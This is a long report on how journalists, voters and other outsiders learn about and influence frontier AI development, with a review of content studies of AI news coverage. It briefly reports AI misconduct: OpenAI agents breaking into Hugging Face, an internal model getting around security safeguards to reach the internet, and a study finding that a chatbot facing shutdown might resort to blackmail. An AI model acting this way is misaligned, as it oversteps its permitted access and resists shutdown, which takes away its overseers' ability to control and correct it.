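# How journalists, citizens and other outsiders shape public understanding of the race to superintelligence

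## Who the outsiders are and how they can affect AI development

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They decide when to train a new system, when to release it and how much to publish about it. Almost everyone else learns of these decisions second-hand. In *VET*, a framework for sorting public claims about AI, Morris (2026) points out that most adults have no access to formal teaching on the subject, so news and social media shape much of what they know. Journalists, campaigners, academics, voters and local officials all try to influence the technology from outside these companies. Some want to slow its development, some want to speed it up, and many just want to know what is happening.

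### The basic terms

Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The term implies more capability than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Morris describes as AI that can meet or surpass human performance on nearly all tasks. Much of the public argument is about existential risk, the risk that such a system causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control over its own future.

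Nobody has settled where superintelligence begins. The journalist Jesse Singal acknowledges this in his September 2026 essay *Will AI Kill You?*, though he thinks the technology is getting close. The vagueness now matters in practice. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders favored limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit requires a way to measure capability, and outsiders who want to hold the company to it will need to see the measurements.

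The race is the competition among AI companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable systems first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of how close the race is. He wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, describes the race as a fight among a few unregulated companies for market share and investors' cash, with Anthropic currently in front.

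It matters which race people have in mind. An American law could slow domestic competition for market share, since it would bind all the American companies at once, but it would not bind Chinese laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned both of a commercial "race to the bottom" and of leaving the technology to authoritarian powers.

An insider works for, or holds power in, a company that builds frontier AI. Everyone else is an outsider. This report uses "frontier" as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) does, for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A non-specialist has no technical training in AI, even if they know a great deal about law, politics, journalism or the town where a company wants to build. A professor of machine learning can be a specialist outsider, and a company's lobbyist can be a non-specialist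 insider. Ministers and judges are also outsiders, though they have powers that columnists lack.

People and money both cross the line between insiders and outsiders. Jacob Coxon had worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, which made him an outsider with an insider's knowledge. Outsiders also become insiders. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 AI companies, including Google, on their openness, and Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalized the scores by then, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Singal tells his readers that he donates to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety, and knows some of the people involved. Philanthropic grants pay some of the reporters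 who cover AI, and some of the donors also fund AI safety groups.

Companies also pay for research and campaigning that the public may take for independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to disclose their financial relationships, and anyone moving between auditing and industry to observe a cooling-off period. Anthropic helped to fund Public First, which backs candidates who favor stricter AI rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Such ties don't disqualify a source, and a former employee may be the only person free to describe what happened. But the connection that gives someone knowledge can also give that person a stake, which readers can allow for only if the connection is disclosed.

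### A short chronology, 2014 to 2026

- 2014: Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, published *Superintelligence*, and scholars and technologists argued over whether a machine pursuing a harmless-sounding goal could wipe out humanity along the way.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave the general public a capable chatbot.
- March 2023: researchers and technology executives signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
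- May 2023: the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.
- October 2025: the signatories of a further open letter asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
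- July 2026: a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models.
- September 2026: Coxon resigned, Amodei called for slower development, and OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats won midterm elections in which, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, reported, many had campaigned against the AI industry.
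- November 30, 2026: Anthropic said that it had put off training its next model until at least January, and OpenAI published its proposal for limits, both of which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, covered for Axios.

### The information gap

The companies hold the models, the results of their own tests and the logs of what went wrong. Brundage and colleagues write that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how companies build, test and safeguard frontier systems. They add that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Assessors limited to these sources usually can't tell under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

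Wan and colleagues report that the average company's transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the drop may have occurred because the team rewrote its indicators and added companies between the two editions. Still, scores fell for several companies assessed in both years, including Meta (down 29 points), OpenAI (down 14) and Anthropic (down 5). Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens once people start using the models. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reports, so outsiders cannot rule out that a model had already seen some of the questions. IBM scored 95, so disclosure on this scale seems possible, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may have more to gain from it.

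The simplest way for outsiders to get around the information gap is to read what the companies choose to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on their promises using only their own disclosures. Most of those promises didn't require the companies to publish anything, so a low score could mean either that a company broke its promises or that it kept them without saying so.

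Leaks and resignations reveal what companies would rather keep private. They depend on individuals willing to risk their careers, which is why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended clear protection for whistleblowers. It also recommended legal protection (a "safe harbor") for outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith, and a system for reporting harmful incidents after release.

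Independent evaluators can see more than the public does, but developers largely set the terms. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access under one-off contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate its agents' behavior. Singal calls METR's report jarring and says OpenAI tightly restricted what METR could examine. OpenAI held the logs but did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it.

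Legal compulsion is the remaining way, and it can make a company's claims more credible, as it did with Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical post on a personal blog, argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Yet the blogger believes that Anthropic did delay something, because by his account the company had already mentioned it in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. A false statement in a prospectus usually carries much more legal risk than one in an essay. He writes that the prospectus put the delay at "more than a month" and explained that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders still have to take Anthropic's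 word for the exact dates.

### Four links from disclosure to decision

Once outsiders have a piece of information, its effect on AI development usually depends on four steps. First, the information becomes public. Second, journalists and commentators select some of it and frame it. Third, public opinion changes, either in what people believe or in how much weight they give the issue when they judge politicians or vote (its salience). Fourth, a company or a government acts.

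Any of the links can fail. A damaging test result may sit unread in an appendix, or heavy coverage may reach people who have already made up their minds. Nobody has measured how often each link holds, but if each of the four held half the time, independently of the others, only one disclosure in sixteen would lead to a decision. Good evidence for one link, such as an experiment in which a headline changes readers' answers, is therefore weak evidence for the whole chain.

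It is easy to confuse what voters believe about AI (content) with how much it affects their vote (salience). Two-thirds of voters in November 2026 said that AI would harm society more than help it, according to an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. A voter can firmly hold this view and still choose a senator based on the price of groceries.

The step from public opinion to action is the hardest to observe, because decision-makers rarely say that public pressure moved them. Anthropic's delay followed months of alarming news and came within weeks of an election that went badly for the AI industry's allies. Lotz reports that Amodei called the delay a proactive choice that no security incident had prompted. He may be right, or public pressure may have made the choice easier, and the order of events fits both accounts. Insiders can also shape public opinion. When Amodei publishes an essay and news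 outlets cover it, a later poll may partly reflect his own message.

Some routes skip links altogether:

- A minister reads a report that no newspaper has covered and changes a bill.
- Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased models, Brundage and colleagues write, and the developers dealt with them before release. Public opinion had no part in it.
- An insurer refuses to cover harm from AI, and a customer decides not to buy.

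These routes favor outsiders who have expertise or access. Most non-specialists have neither, which leaves them with the longer chain.

### Agenda-setting and framing

Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important. To test the idea, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential campaign, and compared the answers with what the news media had covered. Their 1972 paper reported a close match, though a match alone can't show whether editors influenced voters' priorities or responded to them.

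Singal describes a surge of media attention to Coxon and to AI safety after Coxon's resignation. Suppose a pollster had asked people before and after the surge to name the country's most important problem, and more of them said "AI" the second time. If nothing else explained the rise, that would be agenda-setting, even if nobody had changed their mind about whether AI is dangerous.

Framing is choosing which aspects of an issue to stress, which affects how people interpret it. According to Tech Trenches, for example, Anthropic's prospectus listed the delay among the risk factors, beside a warning that safety measures could reduce the company's revenue and slow it relative to competitors. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the same delay as Anthropic holding itself to a higher standard. Both descriptions can be true, but an investor reading the first may think about lost sales, while a citizen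 hearing the second may think about responsibility.

Journalists also frame the issue, sometimes more strongly than their sources intended. Morris says that some who signed the May 2023 statement may only have wanted to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, while headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near. She cites only one article, which doesn't show how common such headlines were. She sorts American media narratives about AI into four types: Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy. Hype and Doom both assume that AI is powerful and improving fast, and differ only over whether the result will be wonderful or terrible. Denial and Normalcy present AI as less capable or slower to advance. A reader who mostly sees Hype and Doom might therefore become convinced that superintelligence is coming without deciding whether to fear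 it.

### The decisions at stake

Companies decide whether to release a model, whether to pause training and, where no law applies, what to disclose. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would hold back its latest model over safety concerns. Lotz writes that it had also delayed training that month after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. In November, Anthropic added an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Outsiders can praise or shame a company over such choices, refuse to buy from it, or ask a legislature to take the choice away.

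Elected outsiders have formal power through legislation. American states have led so far, and Congress has been arguing over whether a federal law should preempt, or override, state laws. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard, so that states could go further in most areas.

Voters come closest to deciding directly when they vote on where companies can build data centers, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. In November 2026 most of the local ballot measures to restrict data centers passed, though Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that the successful measures included 21 in Ohio and ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. A town that keeps a data center out can't stop the company from building it somewhere else.

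International agreements are the hardest for outsiders to influence. A deal between the United States and China to limit the training of the most powerful systems would need both governments, and an American voter can put pressure on only one of them. Each government would also want some way to check on the other's laboratories.

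## Content studies of news coverage of AI risk

Media researchers use content analysis to measure what journalists have told people about AI. They collect a sample of articles, sort each one into categories under written rules, and count the articles in each category. A count is better than an impression because someone else can check it. But it depends on choices that researchers have made very differently. As a result, different published studies support the views that journalists hype AI, that they frighten people about it, and that they are fairly sober.

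### How a content analysis works

Researchers first decide which articles to include. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, searched a database for articles with AI as a main subject that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published from July 2021 to June 2022. They kept the 208 that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. A looser rule would have let in articles that mention AI in passing, and probably changed the mix of topics.

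The team then writes a codebook, which sets the rules for sorting articles. Vicsek and colleagues used 40 variables, such as whether an article stresses drawbacks or benefits and whom it quotes. Codebooks involve a lot of judgment. For example, a story about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face could go under cyberattacks, loss of control or corporate negligence, and if the codebook allows only one label per story, the coder has to pick one.

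Two people can apply the same rules differently, so researchers have several coders read some of the same articles and measure how well they agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agree no more than they would by chance. The correction for chance matters most for rare topics. If two coders ignored the articles and each answered "no" at random nine times in ten, they would still agree 82 percent of the time. Vicsek and colleagues trained three graduate students, whose alphas generally exceeded 0.80, a level researchers usually accept as reliable. A high alpha shows that coders read the rules the same way, though the rules themselves may still be poor.

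People can code a few hundred articles, while a language model can code tens of thousands. Researchers who use a model normally code a small sample by hand and treat it as the answer key. Precision is the share of the model's labels in a category that match the key, and recall is the share of the key's labels that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

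Models can classify more articles than students can, but their errors may distort the totals more. A tired student makes scattered mistakes, while a model may misapply a category in the same way thousands of times.

### The older studies

In one of the first long-term studies of AI news, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz tracked coverage in The New York Times from 1986 to 2016, paying online workers to rate the passages that mentioned AI. Coverage rose sharply from 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period, although worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years. Horvitz himself worked in the industry, as a senior researcher at Microsoft.

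In 2018 J. Scott Brennen led a study at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism on British news coverage of AI. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which Nielsen wrote while he directed the institute. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia.

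Nielsen also describes a review of 30 published studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and coauthors. Most of the studies found that coverage was growing fast, was positive about AI and treated it as an economic story. Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 articles published between 2020 and early 2025 and reached similar conclusions, but found that coverage became more critical, and at times alarmist, after the release of ChatGPT. The two reviews probably share many studies, so they don't independently confirm each other. The evidence also leans toward the United States and Britain, since 31 of Sanguinetti's 55 articles include American or British media.

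Freie Universität Berlin (2026) describes Bárbara Mota's study of 6,829 articles published from 2010 to 2024 in twelve major newspapers, six from the richer countries of the global North and six from the global South. Mota used software to group words that tend to occur together (topic modeling) and to score how positive or negative each text is (sentiment analysis). She found that AI became a political subject in two steps. The first followed the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters. The second followed the release of ChatGPT, when coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in two years.

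Mota found that newspapers in the North and South covered AI in fundamentally different ways, and Sanguinetti cites a twelve-country comparison with a similar result. Northern papers were more negative and wrote about regulation, ethics and jobs, while southern papers were more positive and presented AI as a solution in fields such as health. A finding that coverage is mostly positive overall may therefore hide quite different national debates.

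### How much coverage concerns existential risk

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos report the largest count of AI harms in the news. They searched English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024 for 41 keywords and collected about 1.2 million links. They removed corporate blogs and outlets without a usable rating for political bias, then lost most of the rest to paywalls and dead links, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarized each harm in a sentence and sorted the sentences into categories. It found harms in 16,312 articles.

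Among the articles that reported a harm, the shares that mentioned each kind were:

- societal risks, such as job losses and deception: 50.6 percent
- legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination: 32.9 percent
- cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health: 14.2 percent
- content safety risks, such as abusive or violent material: 8.3 percent
- existential risks, including loss of control: 7.2 percent
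- environmental risks: 1.9 percent

Existential risk ranks fifth of six. The percentages leave out articles that reported no harm. Fewer than 3 percent of all the articles the team downloaded raised existential risk.

The ranking is less reliable than the percentages make it look. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 harm statements by hand and agreed almost perfectly (alpha of 0.97), but GPT-4o's average F1 score against their labels was only 0.60. Allaham and colleagues dropped six of their twelve broad categories because the model missed too many cases in them. Existential risk ranks eighth in the hand-coded sample, which includes all twelve.

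GPT-4o identified existential risk more accurately than most other categories. It caught 36 of the 38 statements that the researchers had put in that category and wrongly added about 12 more. If it made the same errors across the whole collection, the true share would be closer to 6 percent than 7. The prompt printed in the paper's appendix mistakenly defines existential threats as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness and transparency, which is nearly word for word the definition of the ethics category. Since GPT-4o still matched the researchers' labels well, it seems to have relied on the category's name and ignored the definition.

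The regional figures also need careful reading. Existential risk appeared in 9.0 percent of harm articles in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 percent in North America, with the lowest share in Africa. But Britain and Ireland supplied 87 percent of the European articles. In Oceania, 23.1 percent of right-leaning outlets' articles covered existential risk and 61.5 percent covered societal risks. These percentages match three and eight articles out of thirteen, so the sample may be very small, and according to the study such outlets were only marginally present.

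Allaham and colleagues conclude that news outlets give more attention to tangible present harms than to what public figures say about superintelligence. That seems right for the period as a whole. But they pooled 34 months of coverage, so a brief surge in stories about extinction would not be visible in the average. One could have occurred in May 2023, for example, when company heads signed the statement on extinction.

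*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, shows how much the choice of categories matters. It covers the same months and probably many of the same articles, but only six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers sorted harms from 12,385 articles into the seven categories of MIT's AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of risks. GPT-4o achieved an F1 of 0.90 against a hand-coded sample of 300. Extinction has no category of its own. It falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with chatbots whose guardrails break easily, and that category appeared in 20.0 percent of the American harm articles. News coverage can therefore be cited as evidence that existential risk is neglected (7 percent) or that AI safety is prominent (20 percent).

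The six-country paper also compares American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 36.7 percent of harm articles from left-wing outlets and 25.7 percent of those from right-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets more often covered malicious use (43.1 percent against 36.2 percent) and, more surprisingly, discrimination and toxic content (36.1 percent against 24.9 percent).

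Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of color and that ChatGPT was skewed against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of color and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Both kinds of story count toward the same total, though a law that satisfied one group of readers might well anger the other.

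Safety stories also differed by the outlet's politics. Right-wing outlets wrote about AI wiping out humanity or escaping its control, while left-wing outlets wrote about systems that don't work well enough. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but don't measure how common it is. It does fit their figures for 27 countries, where existential risk appears in 9.1 percent of harm articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8 percent from left-wing ones. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-wing outlets, so a few prolific publications could account for much of the pattern.

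### Hype, alarm or caution

Nielsen argues that coverage mostly adds to the hype because industry leads the reporting and journalists often take claims about what AI can do at face value. He grants that some outlets run stories about killer robots. He also cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who uses "AI panic" to describe journalism that emphasizes possible extinction and so draws attention away from present problems such as discrimination.

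Vicsek and colleagues disagree with both descriptions, at least for their three newspapers. Their definition of hype requires both grandiose positive language and a rise in coverage, so an article predicting doom does not count. Few articles used such language, and those that did usually confined it to a sentence or two from someone developing the product. Disappointment was more common, as in a New York Times article on how IBM's Watson had fallen short of what was promised. Over half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. Only five of the 208 mentioned mass job losses, and the words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared.

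The article was published in 2026, but every text it analyzes predates ChatGPT, and the year it covers was a lull between two peaks of attention. It describes a time when reporters treated AI as an ordinary technology with some uses and many faults, which is close to what Morris calls Normalcy.

Even within that year, the tone varied a great deal by newspaper and source. In the table, "invested" means the person had a stake in the AI product the article discussed.

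| Articles | Number | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| Quoting only invested people | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Quoting invested people and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Quoting no invested people, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |

Overall, 46 percent of the articles stressed benefits and 37 percent stressed costs. Much of that lead comes from The Wall Street Journal, which published nearly half of the sample. If each newspaper counted equally, the figures would be about 42 and 40 percent, so whether coverage looks positive depends on how the newspapers are weighted.

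The gap between 71 and 12 percent may arise because quoting only developers makes an article favorable, but the kind of story could also affect both whom an article quotes and how favorable it is. A report on a product launch will tend to quote the company and describe what the product does, whereas a column attacking facial recognition may quote nobody. Journalists can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38 percent of those in The New York Times still stressed costs, against 7 percent in The Wall Street Journal. Both groups were small, since only 52 articles across all three papers fell into this category.

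Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as invested when they discussed systems they were building, and found them noticeably upbeat about their own work. A professor outside the AI companies can still have work of their own to promote. Activists, the most critical group, appeared in only eight articles.

Counting who appears in an article also doesn't show how the reporter treats them, since a critic can be quoted as an authority or as a crank. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* therefore looks at both how often New York Times reporters quoted people from outside the industry and how they framed them, in articles from January to March 2024.

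The evidence that coverage is alarmist comes more from headlines, and from the months after ChatGPT's release. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) covers 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in five countries, published in the six months before and after the release. The number of headlines about AI grew more than fivefold, while positive sentiment fell by 26 percent and negative sentiment rose by 59 percent.

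Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an index of "AI anxiety", meant to capture headlines that present AI as alien and beyond human control. They started from features such as sentences with AI as the actor, words about the future and clickbait punctuation, and combined the nine that worked best. The index rose by 61 percent in regional newspapers and fell by 7 percent in national ones. The index is shaky because its internal consistency was 0.59, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want, which suggests that the features don't all measure the same thing. Still, the difference suggests that a researcher who reads only national papers could miss where headlines became more alarming.

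Some of the dispute between alarm and caution may arise because Sanguinetti and Palomo coded headlines, while Vicsek and colleagues coded whole articles. Editors write headlines to win clicks, so a careful report can have a frightening headline. Period matters too, because Sanguinetti and Palomo's study begins just as the other is ending.

Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same newspaper. Ranieri, in *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed 104 articles in the Brazilian dailies O Globo and Folha de S.Paulo and judged the coverage superficial and uncritical. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied reporting from June 2020 to September 2023 in Folha, The New York Times and the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant, and found it full of tension and uncertainty, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*.

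Magalhães and Smit propose the term "mediated technological drama" as an alternative to hype. In their account, news about AI resembles a play in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power, and journalists are also characters. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to climate change. A codebook that sorts articles into positive and negative does not capture such comparisons well, because they make AI sound both dangerous and tremendously powerful, and a company might not mind its technology being seen as powerful. The account also helps explain the disagreement over Folha. Both teams could be right, because a newspaper can report a power struggle vividly while explaining very little about the technology.

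*AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the editorial for a *Digital Journalism* issue on the subject, treats hype more broadly, as a system embedded in newsroom norms, labor politics and the industry's rhetoric. On this view, even a skeptical article can feed hype, for instance by accepting a company's idea of what is worth discussing. That may be true, but content analysis can't test the claim, because no number of skeptical articles could count against it.

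The charge of hype is best supported as a claim about sourcing, where the British figures are consistent with those of Vicsek and colleagues. It is weak as a claim about extravagant language, at least for leading American newspapers before ChatGPT. The charge of alarm has decent support for headlines after November 2022, but little for AI news in general up to late 2024, when most articles about harm concerned jobs, deception, privacy and bias. Weiss-Blatt could reply that a few extinction stories in prominent places matter more than their share of coverage suggests, and none of these counts measures prominence.

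### Whether journalists present AI as inevitable

Magalhães rejects the claim that journalists systematically hyped AI, but he says they served the interests of the big technology companies by presenting it as inevitable. He also says they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. He and Smit call the pattern "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that the coverage treats AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. A very critical article can fit this description, and so can one that supports strict regulation but assumes that the only choice is how to manage AI's impact.

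Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin take a similar view in an article summarized by UMass Amherst. They divide hype into five types and argue that one of them, the messages that news organizations send through their reporting and their own use of AI, sometimes reinforces a sense of inevitability. Like the editorial on hype, the article makes a conceptual argument that isn't based on a count of news coverage.

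The figures from Vicsek and colleagues are only indirect evidence on the claim of inevitability. Unless an article called a cost or benefit unlikely, their coders did not distinguish between possible and certain outcomes, and a test of inevitability needs that distinction. In the study, 90 percent of articles focused on the present. Of the 41 percent that compared the present with the future, the great majority expected improvement. Vicsek and colleagues think that a steady focus on the present may lead readers to expect things to stay much as they are, which is almost the opposite of expecting an unstoppable transformation. The near absence of activists from the coverage, however, fits Magalhães's complaint that newspapers gave resistance too little space.

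It also matters what journalists are said to treat as inevitable. A reporter who takes chatbots in offices for granted is mostly describing something that has already happened, and Magalhães himself accepts that companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid. A reporter who writes that superintelligence is only a matter of time is making a forecast. The claim that China will build it if America doesn't is a political argument, which a reporter may be repeating on someone's behalf.

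A direct test of the inevitability claim would count how many articles about decisions to build, train or release an AI system mention the option of not doing so. None of the researchers discussed here has done this. Coverage of the company pauses of autumn 2026 would be good material, because those stories were about a choice to wait. For now, the claim is a plausible reading of three newspapers up to September 2023, and how common the pattern was is unknown.

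### The coverage of 2026, and the readers

None of these studies covers September 2026, when Coxon resigned, Amodei called for slower development, and Singal saw media attention to superintelligence surge. The sample used by Allaham and colleagues ends in October 2024, and Mota's ends the same year. Singal may well be right, but his is one journalist's observation, and he gives no breakdown of what the stories said.

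Quoting the 7 percent figure for existential risk as a description of today's news would be a mistake. A new study could apply the same codebook to articles from 2026 and compare the results directly. That would take much less work than the original study because the prompts are public, though someone should fix the definition first. But academic publishing is slow. Vicsek and colleagues' article appeared three and a half years after the last newspaper story in its sample.

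A count of articles is also a poor guide to what people saw, because it gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a short item that hardly anyone opened. Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted for the 27-country study, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so they probably missed much of what subscribers read. Sanguinetti left out research that looked only at social media or video platforms, where many people get their news. Only four of the 55 articles in the review examined pictures, although a reader may remember a picture of a robot with glowing red eyes and forget the article it illustrated.

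The tone of the news also doesn't reveal what readers believe. Sanguinetti found a lack of studies that connect the two, although many authors called for them. The limited evidence suggests that they can differ. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite the 2023 edition of the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, in which digital news outlets were 42 percent optimistic about AI and 13 percent pessimistic, while opinions on social media were 23 percent optimistic and 31 percent pessimistic. Readers may have discounted the optimistic coverage, or people who post about AI may be more pessimistic than people who read about it, and counting more articles wouldn't show which explanation is right.

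## Where AI reporters get their information, framing and money

Counts of the people quoted in AI stories suggest that companies supply much of the material, but they don't show how a company's claim gets into a story or who paid for the reporter's time. The best evidence on those questions comes from journalists' accounts of their own work and from records of grants and contracts. That evidence is patchy, and many critics of AI journalism have a stake in it.

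### From announcement to story

Before releasing a model, a company may brief a few reporters under embargo, which means that they get the details early and promise not to publish before a set time. Embargoes are common in technology and science journalism, and they are useful because a reporter with two days can do more than one with two hours. But the company chooses who gets the early briefing, and a reporter who has annoyed the press office may have to start writing when competitors have already finished.

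The briefing typically includes an interview with an executive and a table of scores on standard tests (benchmarks) in which the new model beats its rivals. The company may have run many of the tests itself. The reporter can call an outside expert, but the expert may not have used the model either. The safest thing to write is that the company says its model is better, which is accurate but also passes the company's claim on to readers. The briefed reporters all publish when the embargo lifts.

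After a launch, three different news sites will probably run much the same story, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. Felix Simon, who researches AI and news at Oxford, told the outlet that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic pointed to social media, where a reporter whose feed is full of one subject comes to feel that everyone is discussing it.

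Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, thinks the biggest problem is speed. She most misses follow-up stories about whether the product worked, whether people adopted it and whether it solved a problem. By the time anyone can answer those questions, newsrooms have often moved on to the next release. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays reporters to cover AI, similarly says in its appeal to donors (Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*) that even a well-informed technology desk will tend to put model releases and funding deals ahead of longer-term trends.

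These are the impressions of experienced people, none of whom gives a count of follow-ups. Someone could produce one with fairly little effort by taking a hundred launch stories and checking how many outlets returned to the company's claims within six months.

The companies' critics depend on them for material too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post article, describes an event in Berkeley, California, where panelists advised online video makers to look for ideas in research papers, including those by AI companies. One panelist, Drew Spartz, had made a video about Anthropic's finding that a chatbot facing shutdown might turn to blackmail. The video flopped at first. Then Spartz found another detail in Anthropic's paper and changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, and the video got 10 million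 views. Anthropic had published the findings itself, so a company that wanted less of this attention could publish less.

Newspapers also have reason to prefer frightening stories about AI. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of "AI panic", quotes a Guardian writer who said that his article on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. Two articles are weak evidence, but an editor who saw those figures would probably favor worst-case stories.

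### The race frame

Reporters covering a launch need context, and the easiest to supply is who is now ahead. Political reporters have covered elections this way for generations. In Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Jockeying for attention*, Andy Lee Roth and Shealeigh Voitl summarize the research on "horse race" election coverage. Scholars have found that it can increase distrust of politicians and news outlets, misreport polls and leave the public uninformed. It also tends to exaggerate the leader's strengths and the weaknesses of whoever is behind. Roth and Voitl see the same tendency in a Wall Street Journal article about how Apple fell behind in AI. They recommend "Not the odds, but the stakes," a rule that the journalism professor Jay Rosen proposed for election coverage.

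The comparison with election coverage works well for attention, because a paragraph on who is winning takes the place of one on what the product will do to people's jobs. It works less well in other ways, since an election has a date and an official count, while nobody has agreed on what would end the AI race. Independent pollsters usually measure who leads an election, but AI companies publish many of their own scores, so coverage of who is ahead in AI may be even less reliable. The findings about distrust come from politics, and Roth and Voitl cite no experiment that tests them on AI stories.

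Competition is also one of the stakes in AI, which it usually isn't in an election. If a company cuts its safety testing because a rival is about to release a model, a story about who is ahead is partly about danger. Under Rosen's rule, a reporter would explain that connection, which a ranking of the companies leaves out.

The contest with China has a more specific history, in which companies played a large part. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, begins with Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied data and software to AI developers and the Pentagon. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang told the new president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement, "America Must Win the AI War." A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

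By then the argument was about eight years old. In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defense contractors and technology companies soon began to cite it. Transformer gives several examples:

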